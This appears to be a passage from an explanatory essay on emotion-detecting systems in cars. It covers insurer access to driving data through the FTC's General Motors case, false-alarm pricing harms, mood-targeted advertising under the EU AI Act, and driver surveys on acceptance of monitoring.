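Insurers have an interest in knowing who drives angry, and driving data can reach them through other companies. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that General Motors had collected drivers' locations and behaviour, including hard braking and speeding, and sold the data without adequate consent. Credit-reporting companies used the data in reports that insurers consulted when setting prices. The settlement bars General Motors from giving such data to these companies for five years. The case did not involve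 emotional data, but if a car stored such data, they could reach insurers in the same way.

The European Commission accepts that an insurer that prices by driving data may charge more for speeding, if the increase is proportionate to the risk. Anger is harder to defend as a basis for pricing. If a detector raised false alarms on 10 per cent of calm trips, someone who made 500 calm trips a year would have 50 recorded as angry. People whose faces the software often misread as angry would pay more without driving any worse. An insurer that can already measure speeding and braking also has less need to infer the driver's emotions.

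Advertisers could use emotional data to time their offers. A car might suggest a fast-food restaurant when the driver seemed sad, or offer a paid upgrade when the driver seemed excited. The EU AI Act's workplace ban does not prevent this for private customers, and the Commission cites voice assistants that detect emotions for advertising as an example outside the ban. Such a system could still break data protection law, consumer law or the Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation.

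The prohibition on manipulation would probably not apply to most calming prompts, because it requires significant harm to occur or be likely. A legal prompt can still be objectionable. Coloured light or scent that works without the driver noticing is hard to resist, even if its purpose is benign. A soothing voice before a difficult handover serves the driver and other road users, but the same voice before a request to renew a subscription exploits a state that the car helped to create.

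Safety is the best reason to accept some intrusion, but only if the system reduces crashes. The EU's distraction cameras address a problem that the Commission links to 10 to 30 per cent of road accidents, whereas visible emotion probably accounts for a much smaller share.

Processing the data inside the car and deleting them at once would remove most of the risk from insurers and employers. The car could still manipulate the driver, since it can choose advertisements to suit a mood without sending any data out. A defensible system would therefore also need a fixed purpose, such as timing handovers, and a way for the driver to turn it off. The Commission warns that continuous monitoring through wearable devices may increase stress, and monitoring drivers at work could have the same effect.

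### What drivers think of being monitored

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Consumer demand for partial driving automation and hands-free driving capability*, surveyed American drivers about systems that steer and control speed. More than half were comfortable with various ways of checking that they were paying attention, and those who thought monitoring would make them safer were more comfortable with it.

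That survey concerned attention, and its results may not extend to emotion. Berens and colleagues heard worries about privacy in interviews about emotion-aware cars, but they spoke to too few people to estimate how common these worries are. The two studies asked different questions, so comparing them cannot show how much less acceptable emotion sensing is than attention sensing.

False alarms could also make drivers less willing to accept monitoring. Carscoops reports that car reviewers have complained about monitoring systems that mistake ordinary blinking and head movements for drowsiness and then tell the driver to take a break. Drivers might resent it even more if a car wrongly told them they were angry.
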